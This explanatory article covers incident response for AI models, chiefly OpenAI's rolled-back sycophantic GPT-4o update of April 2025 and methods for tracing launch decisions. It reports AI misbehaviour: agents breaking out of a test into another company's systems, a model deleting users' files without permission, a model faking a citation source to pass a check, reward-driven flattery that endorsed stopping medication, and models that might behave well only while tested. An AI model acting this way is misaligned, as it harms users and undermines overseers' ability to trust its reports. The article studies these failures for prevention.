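# Incident response for released AI models and the search for decisions that could have prevented harm

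## What counts as an incident in a released AI model?

An incident in a released AI model is an event in which the model causes harm, nearly causes it, or seriously breaks the standards its developer set for it. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own and now often run other software for users. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them to the public and keep changing them after launch. Incident response is the work of preparing for failures in these models, containing them, and finding out afterwards who could have prevented the harm and when. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about what counts as an incident. This matters because people mostly investigate the events that their definition covers.

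### How a model reaches its users

A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which gives the model its general abilities. The developer then shapes how the model answers people. Much of this shaping relies on a reward signal, a score that training uses to make some kinds of response more likely than others. The score may come from human raters, another model that grades answers, or an automatic check such as whether code runs. Training favours whatever scores well, so if raters prefer confident answers, the model becomes more likely to answer confidently, even when it has no grounds for confidence.

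Developers next evaluate the model using fixed sets of test questions and red teamers, people who try to provoke bad behaviour on purpose. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers who spoke 45 languages, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Some evaluations are launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release, while developers only track the results of others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a path with three stages: research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), use by its own employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move. This is one company's recent practice. OpenAI tightened it after its agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

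A model's behaviour can change after launch. Developers put a system prompt, standing instructions in plain text, ahead of each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Editing it can change how the model answers every user within minutes, with no retraining. Developers also retrain the model and release the new version under the same product name. To compare versions, they run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. In a staged rollout, they give the new version to a small share of users and widen the release only if nothing goes wrong. An A/B test measures only what the developer chose to count, such as ratings or how often people come back, so a version can score better in the test and still be worse in some way that nobody counted.

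All this assumes that the developer runs the model as a service, through an app, a website or an API (a connection through which other companies' software sends requests). The model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, then stay on computers the developer controls, and the developer can block a user, edit the system prompt, or return everyone to an earlier version (a rollback). By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and does not see the conversations where problems would first appear. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, excludes open-weight models because the restrictions it proposes would be "largely unenforceable" for them. It also warns about an intermediate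 case, in which a business partner holds its own copy of the weights.

### Written standards of behaviour

We can say that a model broke its developer's standards only if those standards are written down. OpenAI publishes its standards in the *Model Spec* (2025), and the October edition consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, with commentary set apart for human readers. Some rules are hard, such as the prohibition on helping to make a bomb, which no user can lift. Others are defaults, such as tone, which a user can change by asking. A lapse in tone and a violation of a hard rule both breach the standards, but only the violation of a hard rule is obviously serious.

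Not every gap between the document and the model is a fault. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, so some gaps exist because training has yet to catch up. Others arise because training cannot cover every situation, or because a model gave the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behaves differently in new situations. OpenAI uses "serious bug" for cases in which training taught the model something that conflicts with the Spec. It then changes either the behaviour or the Spec, which means the developer can close a breach by rewriting the rule. The Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product, so a fault in a memory feature could hurt someone without breaching the Spec.

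### Harm, near misses and breaches without proven harm

Incidents are easiest to recognise when harm has already occurred. In 2026 several programmers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and entire databases without permission. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists these reports as an incident in its public AI incident monitor, under the heading *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*. An AI system wrote the reasoning for classifying them as an incident, and the OECD cautions against treating the monitor's entries as its official view.

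A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a working safeguard. Designers of reporting systems have to decide whether to collect reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, lists seven basic choices in building such a system, one of which concerns how far a risk has materialised.

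A model can also breach its developer's standard without proven harm to anyone, for example by concealing a mistake or using a tool without permission. Harm may still have occurred and gone unreported, because someone who acted on bad advice often never connects the result with the advice. Developers therefore have to search for these incidents themselves. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes having internal models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, to find places where the user's mood worsened and judge whether the assistant did something wrong that might explain it. A worsened mood doesn't prove that the assistant did something wrong, but it helps investigators choose which parts of conversations to read.

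### Two definitions and a deleted folder

The OECD builds its definition on actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which draws on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, count something as an AI incident when developing an AI system, using it, or a malfunction in it leads directly or indirectly to harm of certain kinds. These are:

- injury to health, including mental health
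- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal protections for fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Misuse counts as an incident, and so does a series of small events that together cause harm. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for cases where harm has not happened but plausibly could, including near misses.

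The hazard category is very wide, though. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models might bring high cybersecurity risks, and the OECD's monitor classified the news as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm (*OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025). A general warning like this therefore gets the same label as a near miss, even though only the near miss has a sequence of events that someone could reconstruct to trace the decisions behind it.

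Developers need definitions that tell staff when to act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an internal response plan with "definitions optimized for operational decision-making", but does not print them. The closest public equivalent is *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI released in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. As Gulf News reported in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a suspected case. The definition does not include harm, but investigators ask whether the event affected anyone outside the company.

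The two approaches can classify the same event differently. In an invented example, a company releases an email assistant, and the company's written standard requires it to ask before doing anything irreversible. A user asks the assistant to clear out old messages, and it permanently deletes an archive folder without asking. The user's employer happens to keep a nightly backup and restores the folder the next morning. Under the OECD's definitions, this is a near miss and therefore a hazard. Under OpenAI's wording, it is misalignment because the assistant broke a constraint.

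If there were no backup and the folder held the only copy of a signed contract, so that the user lost money, the OECD's label would change to incident, because financial loss counts as harm to property. OpenAI's label would not change, because the assistant did the same thing. If instead a thief with a stolen password told the assistant to delete the folder and confirmed when asked, and the assistant complied, the deletion would still be an incident under the OECD's definition. It might not be reportable under the misalignment wording, unless some safety constraint should have stopped it.

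Counting harm is attractive because outsiders can often see it, and the OECD compiles its monitor from public sources. Usually only the developer can see breaches and near misses, but these are the events that come early enough to be useful. A service with a very large number of users will constantly produce minor breaches, so the definition has to include the word "seriously", and someone has to judge what it covers.

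The label also affects what a company does next. OpenAI put the Hugging Face breach through a conventional incident process and disclosed it the next day, by the account in SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. It regarded its agents' activity on a wiki as one more instance of a misalignment that it had already documented in research. Both episodes had effects outside the company. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI concedes that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosing such cases. (Laws on severe incidents add reporting categories of their own.)

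### Why tests before release miss problems

The most obvious reason is that users do things nobody tested. A hundred red teamers can work for months and still try only a small fraction of what the public will try in a week. OpenAI acknowledges that real use includes rare situations that only show up at scale.

Other problems arise only in conditions that a test does not include. O'Brien and colleagues list harmful interactions with other systems and organisations, unexpected forms of misuse, and attacks on infrastructure with a model built into it. In a scenario they invented, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. Tools that run the model as an autonomous agent used to stall a few minutes into each hour. With the higher limit they work properly and spread, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government. Because the model itself never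 changed, testing it alone when the limit rose would have found nothing new.

Some harms develop slowly, and O'Brien and colleagues give the example of job losses that gradually leave a critical industry more vulnerable. Some behaviour also emerges only after many exchanges. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic research suggesting that a model's behaviour can become more harmful after repeated prompts towards self-reflection or emotionally sensitive talk, which a benchmark of single questions would miss. Similarly, in a July 2026 statement that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing deployment evaluations "had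 not captured". OpenAI noticed the behaviour during limited, monitored use by its own staff, which is a fair argument for having such a stage.

Testing before launch also misses the small updates that follow, which developers may examine less closely or not at all. The red-teaming of GPT-4o could not have covered the April 2025 update that made the model overly flattering. OpenAI rolled that update back, according to its response to the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Even when the weights don't change, outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model by connecting it to tools or improving the prompts, so OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound.

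Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. O'Brien and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a deceptive model might detect signs of an evaluation and behave well until it ended. A test could also miss a problem without this kind of concealment. The Indian Express reports that during a citation test in October 2025, one of OpenAI's models could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting site and tried to cite that. If the graders had checked only whether the source existed, the model might well have passed. None of this evidence shows how often each of these gaps lets a problem through. Much of it comes from developers describing their own models, and O'Brien and colleagues were reasoning about mechanisms and did not count cases.

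### Decision points, causes and contributing factors

A decision point is a moment when someone with authority could have acted differently on information available at the time, which is different from a cause. In the version of the deleted folder example where the user lost the contract, suppose the cause was the training reward signal, which gave full marks for a tidy mailbox and deducted nothing for failing to ask. Contributing factors are conditions that made the incident possible or worse without being its only cause. Here, the mail program had no undo button, and the mailboxes used for testing contained nothing worth keeping.

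So far nobody knows who could have prevented the loss. Suppose that ten days before launch a tester reported a deletion without permission, and the launch manager read the report but approved the release anyway. The approval is a decision point because the manager had been warned and could have delayed the release. The engineer's choice of reward signal months earlier was one of the causes, but it was not a decision point if nothing at the time pointed to the danger. The manager did not make the assistant delete anything, and a delay might have achieved nothing if the engineers had failed to find a fix. Identifying a decision point establishes that someone had an opportunity to act, but not that acting would have worked, which is often harder to determine.

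The word "available" in the definition can be hard to apply. If the tester's report sat unread in a queue, the manager had nothing to act on, and investigators would then look at who decided which reports a launch manager sees. It can be just as hard to tell who had authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. If a warning reaches only the advisers, nobody with the authority to accept or reject it has seen it yet.

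Investigators who look only for causes can miss all of this. Under its governance framework, OpenAI's investigations include finding the root cause, but a retrospective on the lessons follows only "if needed". Under the same framework, OpenAI also records why it judged a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement might stop holding. This helps in tracing decisions, because a later reviewer can check the record against what happened. But these records concern severe risks, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so there might never be one for an assistant that is too quick to delete a folder.

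## What went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, so the update violated a written standard whether or not it hurt anyone. The main source on the launch is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-incident review published on 2 May, a week after the rollout. Journalists have since reported employees' accounts, which differ from the review on one important point.

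### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and gave users little information about it. In the release notes, which the technology news site BGR quoted, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

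Users complained immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By Saturday, Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering) and had promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

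OpenAI says that it spent two days monitoring early use and that by Sunday 27 April the behaviour was clearly not what it had expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

The rollback returned users to a model that was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees called the April version HH and the late-March version that replaced it GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In its review, OpenAI describes GG as "more balanced", and it may well have been more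 balanced than HH.

### The suspected cause

OpenAI builds each update by training the model further with several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Engineers test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them into one model.

For the April update, OpenAI combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably made the model even more sycophantic.

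An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.725 to 0.525. If it makes up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.62, so training favours flattery. Other changes can also shift the balance, for example by slightly raising the scores of flattering answers. A team that tested each change alone might find that the frank answer scored higher every time, and still end up with a flattering model after combining the changes. OpenAI's review does not give the real weights.

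Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, suggests in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs up or thumbs down, and used its predictions as a reward. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, but this one would have learned from single answers. Lambert thinks it was too easy to exploit, because training with several rewards tends to improve whichever is easiest to raise. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as users do when they click the thumbs buttons.

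The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. His remark appears in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the case by four former technologists at US federal agencies. OpenAI's review mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

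OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and the explanation is plausible but unproven. The review does not describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that teams who examined the update after the rollback found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked, but do not say how the teams established this.

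### What each check measured

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, including those on behaviour, but no offline evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had already built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

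The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, tested mostly for direct harm by a malicious user, but also covered high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide or health. A model could pass them and still encourage a well-meaning user who wanted praise for a bad business plan. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them mainly to track progress, not to block releases. The company also tests its most advanced models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and has red teamers attack them. OpenAI did not say in the review whether the April update went through either step, and neither was likely to catch excessive praise.

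In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the candidates that had scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI recorded their thumbs up and down, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one candidate, HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had also used thumbs data to train the model, so a good thumbs score was expected and was weak evidence that the answers served users well. A short test also favours answers that please users immediately. OpenAI admitted in its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

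Only the expert testers noticed anything. They are experienced staff who know the Model Spec well and talk with each new model before launch, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. They report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This account and OpenAI's could both be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not name it in its formal test results. The employees were speaking months later, knowing how the launch had turned out, and OpenAI was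 describing its own mistake. The Slack messages would settle the matter, but neither account reproduces them.

### The decision to launch

The update had done well in evaluations and an A/B test, but some testers had a bad feeling about it, and OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI launched it, citing positive signals from users. In the review, OpenAI calls this "the wrong call" and says it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

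Lambert has some sympathy for OpenAI, because he estimates that a developer checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of these looked strong. Models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and researchers are trained to trust what they can measure. He also rejects some colleagues' theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only when people objected. People who train model behaviour at several laboratories told him they were not thinking about keeping users engaged. But the employees who spoke to the Times said that on the product side, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025. Both accounts could be true, because the people who train a model may not be the ones who choose which version to launch.

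Another warning came from outside the company in March, when Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman passed the emails to a few senior staff and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this alerted the company to the new behaviour. The emails were a reason to test for sycophancy before the next update, although they concerned earlier versions and so could not have shown that HH was worse.

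OpenAI did not say in its review who approved the launch or whether that person saw the testers' full comments. Both facts matter for judging whether the approval was a true decision point. Separately, any developer has to settle in its launch rules how much a tester's unease should weigh against good metrics.

### What is known about harm to users

Users posted many alarming answers while the update was live. Georgetown Law lists several: ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick", endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication, and told a user it was proud of them after they described hearing radio signals through the walls. Another user said that after an hour the model began insisting he was a messenger from God. These are users' own reports, but OpenAI confirmed the general pattern, writing that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced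 negative emotions in ways the company had not intended.

It is much harder to show that the update injured anyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. That count covers ChatGPT in general, and neither their article nor OpenAI's review includes an estimate of how many people the April version harmed. One of the few observations tied to the update's dates comes from the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who said he suddenly received at least ten times as many "universal theories" of intelligence and consciousness by email. He called this purely anecdotal.

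By November 2025 OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. They allege that ChatGPT caused the deaths, but no court has found that it did. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in April 2025, sued in August. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update. The Times reports that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for a noose. After the suit OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which is a different fault from the one that led it to roll back the update.

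OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. The figure shows how many vulnerable people a change in the default model can reach, but not whether ChatGPT caused their condition. OpenAI also took the sample after it had replaced GPT-4o as the default model.

### Criticism of the review

The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, the review. His blog post of the same name, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), compares the review to a good post-mortem of a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. Lambert expected people to cite the review as one of the best descriptions of how a developer decides on a release. He also credited the Model Spec,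 because its written rule against sycophancy let people say so plainly that the model had broken it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He argues that OpenAI tests for particular faults it already has in mind, and that it should test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might plausibly get wrong. He would also give the expert testers a veto. His most important objection, which concerns the cause, is that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs data as a reward. He quotes Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, as saying that a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems may cheat fairly harmlessly, but one rewarded for pleasing users will learn to manipulate them. OpenAI defends the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That supports using thumbs-down to find faults,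 but it is a much weaker argument for rewarding thumbs-up.

Mowshowitz also quotes the programmer John Pressman, who complained that OpenAI explained in its review why it should have caught the problem but said little about how the problem arose. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the cause was a simple mistake or something much worse.

In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law listed questions that remained unanswered, including who had authorised the release, how the update had scored on OpenAI's internal measures, and whether the company had told affected users that it now considered their conversations a safety concern. It also linked the failure to staff departures and shorter safety testing in the preceding year. That is possible, but nothing in the brief shows that more staff or time would have changed this launch, since testers did raise a concern and OpenAI went ahead anyway.

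### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the review OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good
- add, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and include sycophancy evaluations in the launch process
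- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The clearest progress is on measuring sycophancy. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o, included a sycophancy score. On a fixed set of messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a similar score as a reward signal in training, so the evaluation measured something GPT-5 had been trained to do well on. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz worries that such training may eventually teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice, though he accepts that less blatant flattery is a large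 improvement for now.

A low sycophancy score did not mean that the model was safe for people in distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts before updating ChatGPT's default model again on 3 October, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) claims that the update cut undesired responses by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that, on a set of difficult conversations about mental health, the August version kept within OpenAI's policies 25% of the time and the October version 94% of the time. The August score was low partly because OpenAI had built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly.

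Hill and Valentino-DeVries report two outside evaluations that also found improvement. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises, but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Neither team tested specifically for flattery, so the results support OpenAI's claims about distress more than its claims about sycophancy.

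Sycophancy scores have since become harder to track. The GPT-5.1 addendum of November 2025 contains none, and none are listed in the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026. OpenAI may still run the test internally. Both documents report on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, which suggests that the launch process now includes part of the research it lacked in April 2025. OpenAI has also made its offline testing more realistic by estimating, for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, how often disallowed content would appear in a sample resembling real user traffic.

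OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about announcements. In May 2026, its *Model Release Notes* announced a small style change to GPT-5.5 Instant, saying that answers would be easier to read and less often overlong. That is more specific than the "subtle changes" of April 2025, but the note listed no known limitations. There is less evidence on whether OpenAI introduced the alpha phase and gave hands-on testing more weight. The GPT-5.1 addendum mentions neither, although it discusses A/B tests. OpenAI has also continued to learn from what users like. It said that users' preferences would help train the GPT-5 component that chooses which model answers a question.

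The promise to block launches over behaviour is the hardest to judge. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though its score on emotional reliance had fallen from 0.986 to 0.945. Early measurements on live users also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly lower than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, at 0.901 compared with 0.967. OpenAI launched it because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

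As in April 2025, OpenAI relied on results from live users and went ahead despite a warning from another test. But this time the live experiments measured how often the model gave bad answers instead of how much people liked its answers, which makes them much better evidence. A small decline on a very difficult test is also not necessarily a reason to stop a launch. OpenAI did not say what score would have stopped either launch, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to holding either model back.

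## How does a review work back from harm to the decisions that allowed it?

OpenAI concluded that launching the April update had been a mistake, and published that conclusion four days after it began the rollback. Once users have complained, it is hard to judge a launch decision fairly, because the reviewer knows how the launch turned out and the people whoSmade the decision did not. Investigators of accidents in hospitals, aircraft and factories have worked on this problem for decades, and AI developers can borrow most of their methods. O'Brien and colleagues place after-action reviews in the last of four stages of responding to an AI incident, alongside repairing the model and restoring service.

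### From evidence to changes

A review of a language model starts by preserving the exact weights, the system prompt, the settings of the reward signals, the test results, a sample of conversations and staff messages about the launch. This must happen quickly because the developer changes the product as part of the response. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt late on the Sunday night, so anyone who later wanted to reproduce the flattery would have needed a copy of the old prompt. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025), which covers methods used in radiation treatment for cancer, describes the same order in the London Protocol, a method for reviewing harm to hospital patients. Investigators secure the medical records and interview staff before they analyse anything.

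Next, investigators build a timeline and record who knew what, and when. Take again the email assistant that deleted the only copy of a user's contract. With invented dates, its timeline might look like this:

| Day, counted from launch | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days before | An engineer sets a reward signal that gives full marks for a tidy mailbox and deducts nothing for failing to ask | The training team, which sees no danger |
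| 10 days before | The assistant deletes a test message without permission, and a tester files a report | The tester |
| 7 days before | The launch manager reads the report | The tester and the launch manager |
| Launch day | The launch manager approves the release | The whole company |
| 21 days after | The assistant deletes the contract | Nobody |
| 23 days after | The user complains | Support staff |

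A reviewer can see from the right-hand column that the first warning was the tester's report, and that the launch manager had a week to act on it. Without that column, the reward signal looks like the obvious mistake, because it came first and caused the deletion.

Investigators also list the safeguards that should have prevented or limited the harm and record what happened to each. The mail program had no undo button. The tests used mailboxes with nothing worth keeping and found no problem. The tester raised a concern, but the launch manager overrode it. These failures need different fixes, and a company that responds to every incident by adding a test will fix only the gaps where a test was missing.

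The timeline and the list of safeguards together point to the choices people made, including things they left undone. A reviewer can put each choice through four tests before calling it a decision point:

- **Information.** Did the person have the relevant facts at the time, in a form they could have understood?
- **Authority.** Could that person, or someone they could reach, have acted on the facts?
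- **Alternative.** Was there something else they could have done with the time, staff and tools they had?
- **Effect.** Would the alternative probably have averted the harm?

Records can largely settle the questions about information and authority. Whether a different choice would have prevented the harm can only be estimated, because that choice was never made. A decision that passes the other tests may still be worth changing even if a different choice only might have prevented the harm, because someone will face the same decision at the next launch.

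Finally, the reviewers assign changes. Each one needs an owner, a deadline and a way to check that it worked. OpenAI's published promises after the April update had no named owners or deadlines, although it said it was working quickly on better evaluations and A/B tests. It may have set owners and deadlines internally.

### Methods for tracing causes

The simplest method is the "5 whys", in which the investigator asks why the harm happened, then why that cause arose, and so on about five times. ChatGPT, for example, flattered people because its training had favoured flattering answers. The training probably did so because of a new reward signal based on users' ratings, which OpenAI had added because it looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. These answers explain the training but not the decision to launch. An investigator who starts by asking why OpenAI released the model reaches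 the testers' doubts in two steps. Both sets of answers are accurate, so what the investigator finds depends on the first question.

Wong and Pawlicki report that hospital investigators often settled on a single cause or a short list, a habit known as "root cause seduction", and often stopped at a human error without asking what caused it. To prevent this, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, has refined root cause analysis into a ten-stage process. Under its rules, every human error has an earlier cause, and a failure to follow procedure can never be the root cause.

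Wong and Pawlicki work through a case with partly invented details, in which a patient received radiation 10 cm from the intended spot because staff had mixed up two reference points. The rules lead the investigator to look for causes behind the error in the chart. The patient had refused the usual tattoo mark, the clinic had brought the treatment forward at short notice, and a planner who had missed the preparatory session took over. The underlying problem was that the clinic had no sound process for deciding which markers staff could use and how to record them.

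A fault tree is a more formal method. The investigator writes the harm at the top of a page and works downwards, splitting each event into the events that produced it. An AND gate joins events that must all occur to cause the event above them, and an OR gate joins events that can each cause it alone. In the GPT-4o case, a flattering model reached the public because training produced it AND no check stopped its release.

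An investigator can also use the tree to estimate how often checks fail together. Suppose a developer relies on three checks, each of which misses a flattering model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three checks fail together in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. If they all miss for the same reason, all three fail together in 30% of cases. OpenAI's checks were not fully independent of its training, since thumbs ratings helped both to create the fault and to test for it. A fault tree is also good for examining effect, because the investigator can remove one event and see whether a route to the harm remains. However, it works best when something has plainly broken, so it is less suited to OpenAI's A/B test, which correctly measured that users liked the new model.

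The psychologist James Reason described safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with harm occurring when the holes in the slices line up. Wong and Pawlicki explain that some holes are active failures, such as a mistake by front-line staff, and others are latent conditions, such as poor training or a shortage of people. Latent conditions deserve more attention because one can produce many different mistakes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on how well the metaphor works, describes the holes as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance. That doesn't fit OpenAI's April 2025 sycophancy incident very well, because neither the company's evaluations nor its A/B test could measure sycophancy well. Another check of the same kind would probably have had the same hole.

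Adding safeguards also makes their failures harder to notice, because when a later safeguard catches a problem, people rarely see that an earlier one let it through. Wong and Pawlicki describe how safeguards then weaken unnoticed as staff look for easier and cheaper ways to work, until none of them works.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, observes that accidents can happen when parts of a system interact badly, even if none has failed. She treats safety as a control problem. To keep a system safe, someone needs a suitable goal, the power to change the system, a correct understanding of it and a way to observe its condition. Investigators who use her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), draw a diagram of everyone who controlled part of the system, with instructions running down and feedback running up. For each person in the diagram, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare,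 investigators record safety responsibilities, unsafe actions, the circumstances that explain those actions, and flaws in the person's understanding of the system.

Wong and Pawlicki summarise a real CAST analysis from a cancer clinic. Therapists were positioning a breast cancer patient with a system that compares the body's surface with a stored reference, but they had the wrong reference open. Halfway through the treatment, they noticed that the patient had shifted. They suspected the board supporting her, found nothing wrong with it and carried on. A hasty investigator could stop at the finding that the therapists used the wrong reference.

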